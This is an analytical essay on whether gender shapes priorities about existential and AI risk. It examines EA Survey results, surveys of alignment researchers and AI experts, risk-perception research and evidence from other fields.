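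Men also gave lower ratings to global poverty, mental health and animal welfare. Elsey and Moss don't report that men rated existential risks higher. Moss and Schmiess found a similar pattern in the previous wave's report, *EA Survey 2020*. Among more engaged respondents, men and others gave longtermist causes similar ratings, but women and non-binary people rated near-term causes higher than men did at every level of engagement.

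If that pattern is right, a movement with more women might care more about poverty and mental health without thinking AI any less dangerous. But the pattern isn't perfectly consistent. In 2019, before any adjustment for other characteristics, men rated AI risk and some other existential risks higher than women did.

One reader of the 2022 results suggested that people who are further from suffering find it easier to prioritize the far future, which would explain why being male and being white both predicted a higher score. The survey had no questions about hardship, so its results can't test this. If the reader is right, recruiting more well-off women would change the movement's priorities less than recruiting people of either sex who had been poor or seriously ill.

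### Long shots and digital minds

The 2022 survey also asked people whether they agreed with several ideas behind these rankings. The last column of the table comes from regressions with the same seven characteristics.

| Idea | Agreed, % | Disagreed, % | Men's agreement, compared with otherwise similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting projects with a low chance of a very large benefit | 66 | 19 | Higher |
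| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good | 46 | 37 | Higher |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I am then more likely to achieve nothing | 37 | 41 | Higher |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other non-biological minds | 27 | 43 | Higher |
| There is a more than 10 per cent chance that ants have experiences such as pain | 56 | 17 | Lower |

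A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its average result. Given a choice between saving nine lives for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000, they take the gamble, because it saves ten lives on average. Someone who accepts this reasoning, and also expects vast numbers of digital minds, will find it easier to accept Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving many people today.

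These answers are better evidence for the critics than the 2007 survey of transhumanists, because they come from effective altruists and allow a direct comparison between men and other people. Overall, more members rejected the claim about digital minds, the most futuristic idea in the table, than accepted it.

The first four ideas tended to go together, and people who held them usually favoured longtermist causes. Agreement that the long-term future matters most correlated at 0.46 with the longtermist score, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the score. In a reply to a reader, Moss said that comfort with long shots predicted the score about equally well. Moss thinks people in EA disagree about these causes more because of how they handle uncertain evidence than because of how much they care about the future.

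Women might favour near-term causes partly because they are warier of projects that will probably achieve nothing. A woman could care as much as a man about people born in 3000 and still doubt that anyone now knows how to help them.

These results fit the idea that the gender gap comes from different values, but they don't show whether the gap is smaller between women and men with the same values. None of the published regressions uses both gender and these values to predict how people rank causes. Rethink Priorities could run that test on data it already has.

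Men were also less likely to agree that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. They may listen less, or they may have fewer chances to learn from people who disagree if most people around them already share their priorities. Older respondents were also less likely to agree.

### How large is the gap?

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, respondents had to choose a single cause from five broad options, and 40.8 per cent chose the long-term future. Men were more likely than women to choose it, while women most often chose global poverty.

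The published chi-squared of 14.65, from about 2,000 respondents, gives an effect size (Cramér's V) of roughly 0.09. That is very small, though slightly larger than for the two moral dilemmas. With an effect that size, the share of men choosing the long-term future was at most about ten percentage points higher than the share of women.

The gap was larger for climate change. After adjusting for other characteristics, Rethink Priorities estimated that women had 1.9 times men's odds of giving it a higher rating, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.4. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 40 per cent of women rated climate change as a top or near-top priority, about 26 per cent of similar men would.

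Rethink Priorities warned that its method probably exaggerated such associations, and the models explained only 2 to 11 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Politics also predicted ratings of climate change more strongly than gender did, with an odds ratio of 2.8 between people on the left or centre left and everyone else.

In 2024, women and non-binary people again rated climate change higher than men did. They also rated mental health higher and, according to Rethink Priorities' summary, global poverty. Rethink Priorities describes all the demographic effects as small compared with the effect of engagement.

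Respondents to that wave also said how they would divide the movement's resources between four groups of causes. On average they gave 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, 36.6 per cent to near-term causes that help people, 24.3 per cent to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0 per cent to other causes. These averages add up to more than 100, so they are approximate. Being a man was only marginally linked to giving longtermist causes a larger share.

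The results don't show that men and women have moved closer together since 2022, because the 2022 and 2024 waves measured different things. Suppose two members both rate every existential risk at 4, but the woman rates poverty and mental health at 4 and the man rates them at 3. On the 2022 measure, they are a full point apart. On the 2024 measure, the woman can give more to poverty and mental health only by giving less to something else. If she gives less to animals, she and the man will give longtermist causes the same share.

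The 2022 score also leaves out climate change, on which women and men differed in both 2019 and 2024. Fewer people rated causes in 2024 (about 1,850) than in 2022 (about 3,000), so a gap of the same size would have been harder to distinguish from chance in 2024.

The movement's change in priorities is hard to explain by gender. Ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since 2015, while men's share of respondents fell from 73.8 to 68.8 per cent. If the proportion of men were the main influence on priorities, AI risk should have become slightly less popular. Men could still rate it higher than women in any given year.

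### What would equal numbers change?

Suppose men would give longtermist causes *d* percentage points more than other members would, on average. The movement's overall average is then the other members' average plus *d* times the proportion of men. If that proportion fell from 68.8 to 50 per cent and nobody changed their mind, the overall average would fall by 0.188 × *d* percentage points.

If *d*, the gap between men and women, were 5 points, having equal numbers of each would lower the average by about 0.9 points, from 35.0 to 34.1 per cent. The 5 is only an illustration and may be too high. If people's answers typically varied by about 25 points around the average, a survey of 1,800 people could reliably distinguish a gender gap from chance only if the gap was above roughly 2.5 points. A result that was barely distinguishable from chance would suggest a gap of around that size, and equal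 numbers would then lower the average by only about half a point.

The result is similar for the 2019 survey. Men made up about 72 per cent of the men and women in it. Even if the gap between them was the full ten points, equal numbers of men and women would have reduced the share choosing the long-term future from 41 to about 39 per cent.

Engagement made a larger difference in 2024. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent of resources to longtermist causes, 9.2 points above the 29.7 per cent that less engaged respondents gave. They gave 29.6 per cent to near-term causes that help people, 16.2 points below the less engaged respondents' 45.8 per cent.

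The roughly tenfold gap between the 9.2 points and the 0.9 in the example exaggerates the importance of engagement, because 9.2 is the whole difference between two groups, while 0.9 is the effect of changing the gender of about a fifth of the members. If the proportion of highly engaged members also fell by 18.8 percentage points, the average would fall by 1.7 points. So with *d* at 5, gender would matter about half as much as engagement, and with *d* at 2.5, about a quarter as much.

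### AI safety researchers

In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, women were slightly less likely than men to think that alignment is fundamentally about controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them. They were also more likely to want the field to draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to think its researchers need a background in subjects such as computer science, mathematics or physics.

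Someone who thinks mainly about control will want ways to restrict an AI system and correct it when it misbehaves, while someone who thinks about coexistence may ask how people and AI systems with different goals could live together safely. A field that favoured one view could easily neglect useful work suggested by the other.

AE Studio calls these views "meaningfully different", but only about a dozen women took part. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.1, the averages for women and men would have to differ by roughly two-thirds of a point before chance became an unlikely explanation. A "slight" difference is probably smaller than that. AE Studio was also exploring many questions, and enough comparisons will produce a few gaps by chance.

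Women weren't unusual in wanting a broader field either. More than 55 per cent of all the researchers agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. The men could therefore bring in psychologists or lawyers themselves, so something other than a lack of women must be stopping them.

MATS provided better evidence in a reply to AE Studio's results. It compared the percentages of men and women interested in each research area, using data from 719 people who gave their gender when they applied for its summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 programme. Men's interest exceeded women's most in mechanistic interpretability, which examines an AI model's internal workings to try to work out how it produces its answers. The largest gap in the other direction was in AI governance, which covers laws, standards and institutions. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, the study of how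 AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict.

Between 170 and 200 of these applicants were probably women, so this pattern is less likely than AE Studio's to be due to chance. MATS thought the gender balance of the fields that feed into each area might explain it. By its estimates, men make up about 80 per cent of software engineering and physics and about 60 per cent of mathematics, while women make up about 60 per cent of the humanities. If that is the whole explanation, a man with a history degree should be as interested in governance as a woman with one. MATS could check this by comparing men and women from the same field.

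These differences are mostly about how to make AI safe, not whether it is dangerous. Someone who studies laws for AI companies may be just as worried about extinction as someone who studies how models work internally. If the field had more women, it might do more governance research and still rank AI above pandemics and climate change.

Even a change in applicants' interests might not affect which research gets done. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. If most of the mentors work on interpretability, extra applicants who prefer governance will compete for the same few places unless MATS recruits more governance mentors.

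### Who joins, stays and decides

The reweighting example assumes that the added women would think like the women already in EA. That may be wrong. Current members knew something about the movement's priorities when they joined, so women who stayed away may differ more from the men. If the added women gave longtermist causes 20 points less than men do, while current women give them 5 points less, the average would fall by considerably more than 0.9 points. The survey can't provide a figure for women who never joined.

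People also change their priorities after they join. In the 2019 survey, 42 per cent of respondents said their main cause was different from the one they had started with. Most of those who switched had started with global poverty, and most moved towards the long-term future. Moss and Schmiess found that highly engaged men and women gave similar ratings to longtermist causes. This could be because the movement persuades both sexes, but it could also be because women who disagree leave or never become highly engaged.

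Moss thinks some people leave EA because they prefer different causes. Replying to a reader of the 2020 results, Moss pointed out that this was the second most common reason people had given in 2019 for losing interest in EA. If more women than men leave for this reason, the survey will understate how much their priorities differed when they joined.

Gender may affect how engaged people are, and if it does, adjusting for engagement hides part of the difference between men's and women's priorities. Suppose women were ten percentage points less likely than men to be highly engaged, perhaps because they felt less welcome. Given the 2024 gap of 9.2 points between highly engaged people and others, that alone would lower women's average for longtermist causes by about 0.9 points. A regression that compares only equally engaged men and women would leave those 0.9 points out of the gender coefficient.

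The engagement question may also favour longtermists. Its highest level describes people who help lead an EA group or work at an EA-aligned organisation. A reader of Elsey and Moss's results objected that someone working at an ordinary global health charity could be just as committed but count as less engaged. Moss agreed that engagement differs from commitment, but replied that people who had pledged to give away part of their income also favoured longtermist causes more than other respondents did.

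The average member doesn't decide where the money goes. Elsey and Moss compared the allocations in a survey from the winter of 2023–24 with those that people at a 2019 forum for EA leaders had considered ideal. The leaders would have given more to AI and other existential risks, and less to global health and farmed animals. According to one reader, people who promoted global health had historically not been invited to that forum, so the leaders' priorities may partly reflect how attendees were chosen.

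In a small group of decision-makers, individual views can matter more than gender. With ten grantmakers who have equal budgets, nine of them men, replacing four of the men with women would lower the longtermist share of their grants by two percentage points if *d* is 5. Replacing one grantmaker who gives everything to longtermist causes with one who gives half would lower it by five points, whatever the sex of either. Some respondents to the 2024 survey would give longtermist causes everything and others would give them nothing, so differences that large exist within the movement.

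## Do men and women judge catastrophic risks differently in general?

Women usually rate hazards as more dangerous than men do, and they are warier of AI. The gap is wide among AI experts, but it mainly concerns harms such as bias and the misuse of data. Neither of the large expert surveys shows that women and men differ in how much they worry about extinction.

The EA Survey doesn't cover women who never joined the movement, but surveys of the public and of AI researchers give some idea of what those women might think.

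### The white male effect

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) analysed a telephone survey of 1,512 randomly chosen Americans from the winter of 1992–93. People rated the health risk from 25 hazards, including nuclear power, smoking and ozone depletion, on a four-point scale from almost none to high.

White women gave higher average ratings than white men for all 25 hazards. Non-white women and men differed clearly only on stress. Flynn and colleagues argue that a biological difference between the sexes should have shown up in both groups, so they suggest power, trust and vulnerability as explanations instead. However, only 214 respondents were non-white, so the survey could easily have missed a modest gap between the women and men in that group.

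Some white men were much less worried than others. Flynn and colleagues started with the least worried white man and kept setting men aside until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else. By then they had set aside 246 of 616, or 40 per cent. (*Gender, race, and perceived risk*, which reports a later national survey, puts the 1994 group at 30 per cent.)

That procedure doesn't prove that the 246 are a distinct type. If every white man were slightly less worried than everyone else, removing enough of the lowest scorers would still close the gap. About 15 per cent of white women and 11 per cent of non-white respondents scored in the same range as the 246.

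The 246 men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents. They were more likely to trust the experts and engineers who run nuclear plants (62.6 per cent against 39.7 per cent) and to accept that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent (31.7 against 20.8). They were also more likely to think that future generations can take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies (64.2 against 46.9).

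Existential-risk researchers don't fit this description well. They worry about dangers that most people rarely think about, and longtermists in particular think future generations need protecting. Most EA Survey respondents also lean left. The attitude they are most likely to share is a willingness to leave decisions about risk to experts, which is one of Cremer and Kemp's complaints.

### Sex or worldview?

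Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) explain the white male effect differently in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. They think people tend to dismiss a claim of danger if it threatens an activity that matters to their group's identity. For example, a man whose status comes from running a factory has a motive to doubt that factories poison rivers.

They tested this on about 1,800 Americans, using two scales. One measured whether people preferred a society with clear ranks and roles (hierarchy) or an equal one. The other measured whether they thought people should fend for themselves (individualism) or depend on each other. Respondents also judged risks from environmental damage, guns and abortion. The theory predicts that men and women with a hierarchical outlook will be defensive about different things, because their standing comes from different roles.

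*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier draft, reports that sex and race influenced risk perception only in combination with certain worldviews. Kahan later wrote for the Cultural Cognition Project that the white male effect occurs only among white men who are both hierarchical and individualist.

This is a strong conclusion to draw from a single survey, which can't show whether people's worldviews shape their fears or their fears shape their worldviews. Flynn and colleagues had also found that race and gender still predicted risk ratings after controlling for income, education, politics and several attitudes, although they didn't use Kahan's scales. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) examined whether people see more risk because they feel vulnerable or unfairly treated. According to Kahan's draft, these feelings had some effect, but sex and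 race still made a difference.

Later work has found similar patterns elsewhere. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* covers "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana. Women there saw environmental risks as more serious than men did, and Black residents saw them as more serious than white residents did. Much of the difference came from white men who readily accepted risk, even though the pollution around them was obvious. Kahan's draft also mentions two studies in which Asian or Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated certain risks as low, so the pattern may not be limited to white men.

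If Kahan is right, the worldview common in a field affects how its members judge risk more than the sex ratio does, and women who share the men's worldview will mostly share their fears. The same desire to protect one's standing could also make people exaggerate a danger. AI safety researchers have more standing if AI is dangerous, and engineers at AI companies have more if it is safe. Kahan and colleagues studied neither group, but both pressures would presumably affect women as well as men.

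### What the public thinks about AI

American women are more worried than men about AI. A February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, reported in *The gender gap in AI* (2026), found that 68 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. Women were also more likely to expect it to harm society over the next 20 years (43 per cent against 36) and half as likely to expect it to do good (11 per cent against 22).

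Unfamiliarity with the technology is probably not the main reason women are less optimistic about AI. In 2024, 39 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women had used a chatbot; by 2026 the figures were 50 and 47 per cent. The gap in optimism did not narrow in the same way. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women in Pew's 2024 survey of the public expected AI to be good for the United States. The gap was about the same in 2026, though the question was worded slightly differently.

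Politics seems to affect perceptions of AI risk differently than the white male effect would suggest. The least worried men in Flynn and colleagues' survey were unusually conservative, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI. Men still saw less risk than women after the researchers controlled for conservatism. So Kahan's explanation may not carry over to AI without changes.

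General caution about risk may explain more of the difference between women's and men's views of AI. Northeastern University (2026) reports a study of Americans and Canadians in which women were more sceptical than men about AI at work only when its economic effects were uncertain. Women's support for companies adopting AI fell faster than men's as the chance of a net gain in jobs fell. *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that women and men who were willing to gamble in a lottery question saw similar risks in AI.

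That result is about jobs, but it suggests how a selection effect might work in EA. Most EA Survey respondents are comfortable with long shots. If the women who join are unusually willing to take them, they may see AI much as the men do, even though women in general don't.

There is less evidence on extinction itself. When British adults are asked to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, about 9 per cent mention AI, and men are much more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons. But when an interviewer brings up nuclear risks, women usually rate them higher than men do. Both results can be right, because a danger can seem serious to someone who wouldn't have thought of it unprompted. Researchers have to think of a danger before they can rate it, so a survey that supplies the list of hazards may miss the most important difference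 between men and women.

### What AI experts think

A gap among experts is harder to attribute to ignorance. Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues. McClain and colleagues found a similar gap for AI. In 2024 they surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for, or spoken at, AI conferences. Of these, 74 per cent were men and 21 per cent women.

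| View | Male experts, % | Female experts, % | Men in the public, % | Women in the public, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 63 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| AI will be bad for the US over the next 20 years | 12 | 23 | 32 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 81 | 64 | 31 | 18 |
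| I will one day trust AI with important decisions for me | 58 | 30 | 18 | 9 |

The 27-point gap between male and female experts in the first row is far too large to be due to chance. It is also wider than the public's ten-point gap, but so few members of the public are optimistic that there is less room for a gap. Comparing odds allows for this. The odds of expecting good effects were about 3.0 times as high for male experts as for female experts, and about 2.1 times as high for men in the public as for women. For excitement, the ratios were closer, at about 2.6 for experts and 2.3 for the public.

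Women were less optimistic than men about AI, mostly because more of them expected it to do equal amounts of good and harm (a gap of 17 percentage points). The share who expected AI to be bad for the country was also higher among women, by 11 points.

Part of the gap may come from what the experts study. McClain and colleagues recruited from conferences on AI ethics and fairness as well as technical ones, and women are a larger share of prominent authors on fairness than on other topics in AI language research. But even if fairness researchers were 40 percentage points less likely than other experts to be optimistic, this would explain the whole gap only if women were about 68 points more likely than men to work on fairness.

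Differences in employer explain even less of the gap between men and women. Experts at private companies were only eight points more optimistic than those at universities, so employer alone would produce a gap of only eight points even if every man worked for a company and every woman for a university.

Female experts were far more worried than male ones about bias, inaccurate information and misuse of data. They were somewhat more worried about people losing contact with each other (45 per cent of women compared with 35 per cent of men). Women and men were about equally worried about job losses and about people using AI to impersonate others.

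McClain and colleagues also asked experts how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. One in five thought this was extremely or very likely, and 56 per cent feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI, but the report doesn't break down either figure by gender. The closest result it reports by gender is that 67 per cent of female experts and 54 per cent of male experts wanted more say over how AI affects their lives.

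The survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) included a more direct question, which asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. In summer 2024 the researchers invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take the survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, 81 per cent of them from men and 18 per cent from women.

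Only 3.4 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry, and another 4.0 per cent named alignment or control. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men named bias, but they don't report a gap between women and men for existential risk. With roughly 670 women answering, the comparison could easily have missed a gap of less than about 1.5 percentage points. Because the overall figure is only 3.4 per cent, a gap close to that size would still make men considerably more or less likely than women to name existential risk.

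Asking people for a single worry also doesn't show how worried they are. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but who sees biased software harming people every week, might well write "bias". In both surveys, most of the people invited didn't respond. The answers date from 2024, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the far more capable systems released since.

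Beliefs about the technology were more clearly linked to fear of extinction than gender was. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of other researchers. That fits Brennan's view that the dispute over AI risk is mostly about facts.

### Moral and philosophical judgement

The 2015 analysis that Beard and Torres rely on helps explain why men give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. It covered 6,100 participants, according to *Meta-analysis provides new insights on gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Levesque, 2015). In one dilemma, you and other townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers when a baby starts to cry. Refusing to smother the baby, like refusing to push the man to his death, could reflect either a strong rule against killing or little concern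 for the lives at stake.

In *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) separated these two motives with process dissociation, which compares dilemmas in which causing harm saves more people with similar ones in which the harm isn't worth it. *U* is the chance that outcomes decide someone's answer, and *D* is the chance that a rule against harm decides it when outcomes don't. When the harm isn't worth it, both motives lead to refusal, so the probability of refusing is *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*. When the harm saves more people, only the rule leads to refusal, so the probability is (1 − *U*) × *D*. The difference between the two refusal rates is *U*.

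Suppose a man refuses to cause harm 80 per cent of the time when the harm isn't worth it and 40 per cent of the time when it saves more people. A woman refuses 90 and 50 per cent of the time. She gives fewer utilitarian answers, but both people refuse 40 points less often when the harm saves more people, so they care equally about outcomes. Her *D* is 0.83 and his is 0.67, which means that the rule against harm influences her more.

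The real results were close to this example. Women were more inclined than men to follow the rule, by 0.57 standard deviations, so the average woman scored higher than about 72 per cent of men. Men were more concerned about outcomes, but by only 0.10 standard deviations, so the average man scored higher than about 54 per cent of women. Friesdorf and colleagues think the difference comes from emotional reactions to causing harm rather than from how people weigh consequences.

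This difference has limited relevance to existential risk, because measures such as stockpiling vaccines or testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour don't require harming anyone, so a strong rule against harm gives no reason to oppose them. The rule would matter for measures that hurt or coerce people, such as the compulsory surveillance that Bostrom considered. A mostly male field might accept such measures too easily, which would link Cremer and Kemp's worry about response risk to gender. But answers to an imaginary dilemma are only weak evidence of how someone would judge a real policy.

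Philosophers have had a similar argument about their own thought experiments. In 2014 Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich presented evidence that women and men respond differently to several famous cases. They suggested that women might leave philosophy because their teachers treat men's intuitions as correct. Such a selection effect could influence existential-risk research through the philosophers who have shaped the field.

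The evidence that women and men have different philosophical intuitions hasn't held up well. In 2015 Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias reported that women and men gave similar answers to most of the cases they tested, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost failed to reproduce most of the differences that Buckwalter and Stich described. Women may leave philosophy for other reasons, but different intuitions now look like a poor explanation.

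### Would more women make AI risk a higher priority?

Women could worry more about AI than men do without ranking it higher relative to other risks. Suppose a man rates the danger from AI at 3 out of 5, pandemics at 2.5 and climate change at 2, and a woman rates each half a point higher. Both still rank AI first and climate change last. A general tendency to see more risk, like the one in Flynn and colleagues' survey, could increase support for preventing disasters without changing which ones people study.

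The AI surveys suggest that having more women in the field would change its emphasis, because female experts' extra worry is concentrated on particular harms. If half of AI researchers were women, and women and men kept their present views, the share whose main worry is bias would rise from about 4.7 to 6 per cent. That is a small change, and O'Donovan and colleagues' results don't suggest that fewer researchers would name extinction. The pattern in EA is similar, as the evidence that women rate near-term causes higher than men do is clearer than the evidence that they rate existential risks lower.

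So the data suggest a modest shift towards present harms, rather than more or less concern about extinction. They also give little support to the idea that AI safety researchers fear AI because most of them are men. Male AI experts are about half as likely as female ones to expect AI to be bad for their country, so something other than sex must explain why the men in AI safety fear AI more than other men in the field do.

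This evidence is indirect, because someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still think it has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people in AI safety hold a similar view. Pew could offer a more direct comparison by publishing its experts' answers on major harm to humans by gender.

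## Has the entry of women changed the findings of other fields?

As women entered medicine and other sciences, researchers paid more attention to women's health and behaviour, and the newcomers probably caused some of that change. There is much less evidence that women and men reach different answers when they study the same question with the same data.

A change in who does research could affect its questions, its design or its conclusions. In heart research, for example, a woman who joins the field might ask why doctors miss heart attacks in women. She might persuade a team testing a drug to enrol both men and women and report results for each sex separately. Or she might disagree with the rest of the team about whether the results show that the drug works.

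### Which questions researchers ask

In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and report that those from all-female teams were 35 per cent more likely to focus on women's health than those from all-male teams. If 10 per cent of the all-male teams' patents focused on women's health, 13.5 per cent of the all-female teams' patents would, so most female inventors were probably working on something else.

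Mostly male teams also produced most of the inventions for women, because they filed so many more patents. McGill News' *Shedding light on the inventor gender gap* gives 373,774 patents from mostly male teams and 56,286 from mostly female teams, with the latter 18.5 per cent more likely to focus on women. Those figures imply that about 85 per cent of female-focused patents came from mostly male teams.

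The 35 per cent figure doesn't show that more female inventors would mean more inventions for women. Women might take jobs in gynaecology that men would otherwise have filled, and those men might have invented the same things. But an earlier paper, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), found the same pattern within disease topics and no sign that women were pushing men out of this work.

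*Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) comes closer to a causal test. It controls for trends in each disease and each technology, so a general surge of interest in breast cancer, for example, would not distort the result. When women's share of inventors in a research area rose by ten percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points.

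Areas with more women leading teams produced more inventions for women, but areas with more women in supporting roles did not. This would be expected if leaders choose the topics, though new demand for a particular technology to treat a particular disease could still have attracted both female leaders and inventions.

Universities provide stronger causal evidence. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women, mainly because they were losing applicants and needed the money. Their professors' research interests had little to do with the decision. *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* (Truffa and Wong, 2024) compares how research changed at a university after it admitted women with how it changed over the same years at universities that switched at other times. This comparison cancels out any rise in interest in gender that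 the women's movement caused equally at all of them.

Three to six years after a university admitted women, its researchers were publishing 44 per cent more papers on women or on sex differences. The absolute change was modest, about one extra paper a year for every 79 additional female students.

Men did most of this new research. They made up 88 per cent of researchers at the start, and the change in the faculty's gender mix explained only 6 per cent of the increase. Researchers who had been there before the switch, mostly men, published 57 per cent more such papers after it.

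Truffa and Wong found several likely reasons. Universities offered more courses on gender, and male researchers wrote more papers with female colleagues. Psychologists often used undergraduates as experimental subjects, and some of them were now women. Men can therefore take up neglected questions if their surroundings change.

### How they design studies

Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues (2017), in *One and a half million medical papers reveal a link*, studied disease research published between 2008 and 2015. They estimated authors' gender from their first names and used a database of medical research to identify papers that analysed differences by sex or gender. Only 3,394 papers, or about two in every thousand, included such an analysis.

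After adjustment for country, disease and medical specialty, a paper's odds of qualifying were 1.66 times as high with a female first author as with a male one, and 1.56 times as high with a female last author. Papers by all-female groups had 3.14 times the odds of papers by all-male groups. The absolute differences were small because few papers qualified. Before adjustment, about 32 in every 10,000 papers with a female first author did, compared with 17 with a male first author.

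The effect could also run in the other direction, because women may prefer areas that already treat sex as important. *Female researchers pay more attention to sex and gender in medicine* (Adams, 2017) reports that the researchers themselves raised this possibility. Adjusting for disease and specialty partly addresses the problem, and it reduced the ratio for first authors from 1.91 to 1.66. But women could still be choosing different projects within a specialty.

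The database also doesn't separate papers written to study sex differences from papers that examined them while testing something else. It leaves out papers that merely state that they found no difference, so it may miss some of the men who checked for one.

The clearest examples of error come from medicine. The same dose of a drug often produces a higher concentration in women's bodies than in men's, so a dose tested only on men may be wrong for women. A male researcher who learned this would, by his own standards, have to change his conclusion, whatever his values.

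It is harder to show that the researchers made this mistake because they were men. According to Adams, some trials excluded women to avoid reproductive harm, and others because hormonal changes would complicate the results or because similar participants were easier to study. Women running these trials might have accepted the same reasons.

### What answers economists give

Economists are useful for comparing women's and men's views because women and men in the field have similar training. *Are Disagreements Among Male and Female Economists Marginal at Best?* (May, McGarvey and Whaples, 2014) reports a survey of members of the American Economic Association. *Different Sight Lines* (May, 2013) explains that the women and men surveyed largely agreed about method and core principles. The women were more likely to favour redistribution and requiring employers to provide health insurance, and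 much less likely to think that women and men have equal job opportunities.

The agreement about method may partly reflect a small sample. The survey had 143 respondents, according to Javdani's *Engendering Pluralism in Economics* (2025). Even if half of them were women, it could easily have missed a gap between men and women of less than about 16 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A later survey of economists in 18 European Union countries did find differences on core principles, as well as on subjects such as genetically modified crops, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Survey of European economists finds sizable gender gaps in opinions* (2018).

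Javdani surveyed a much larger sample, 2,425 economists in 19 countries, in 2017 and 2018. The table shows how many percentage points more likely women were than men to choose each view. The last column compares women and men with similar politics, backgrounds and jobs.

| View | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations make too much profit | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Discrimination is the main reason disadvantaged groups can't get ahead | 16.5 | 8 |
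| Rising income inequality needs serious attention | 9.9 | 3 (could be chance) |
| Government must regulate business to protect the public | 7 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Hard work is no guarantee of success | 3.2 (could be chance) | −5 |

Politics accounts for much of the gap. Women were 12.6 points more likely than men to place themselves on the far left. This suggests that the gap would be smaller in a group whose members had similar politics, as most respondents to the EA Survey do. Gender could still matter, because women's experiences may have moved their politics to the left.

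Most of these questions are partly about values, but some of the disagreements in the American and European surveys were about facts. In the United States, male economists put more weight than female economists on the danger that a higher minimum wage would put unskilled workers out of work. In Europe, female economists were more likely than male economists to reject the claim that strong job protection slows growth.

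But researchers' opinions may not affect their findings. An economist who expects a higher minimum wage to destroy jobs may still publish an estimate showing that it doesn't. To find out whether views affect results, researchers have to give people with different views the same data and compare their analyses.

### Many teams, one dataset

In one such experiment, 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports that a quarter of their estimates were clearly negative, 16.9 per cent were clearly positive and the rest could not be distinguished from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23 and judging that the data couldn't test it in 12. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the variation.

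Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the experiment and disagreed. The organisers had asked participants beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Of the estimates from teams that wanted tougher laws, 11.9 per cent were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent of those from teams that wanted more relaxed laws.

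The original analysis had compared teams that used similar statistical models. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect, because researchers' views influenced which models they chose. They trace about two-thirds of the gap to five choices in setting up the analysis. In the EA Survey, adjusting for engagement can hide a gender difference in the same way.

Their result may not hold up. Few teams wanted tougher laws, and the difference between the two groups' average estimates was small in the raw data. It became about two and a half times as large only after adjustment, mainly for the teams' disciplines.

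Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, say that a coding error removed 80 data points, from four teams, that contradicted the theory. When they restored those points, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that the sample was small. If the result depends on data from four teams, the experiment is too small to settle the matter.

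Experiments with AI systems avoid the shortage of teams. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned AI agents opposing beliefs and had them analyse data on subjects from political science to biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. This shows that prior beliefs can steer an analysis when the data leave enough room for interpretation, but an agent assigned a belief may be more biased than a human who holds it.

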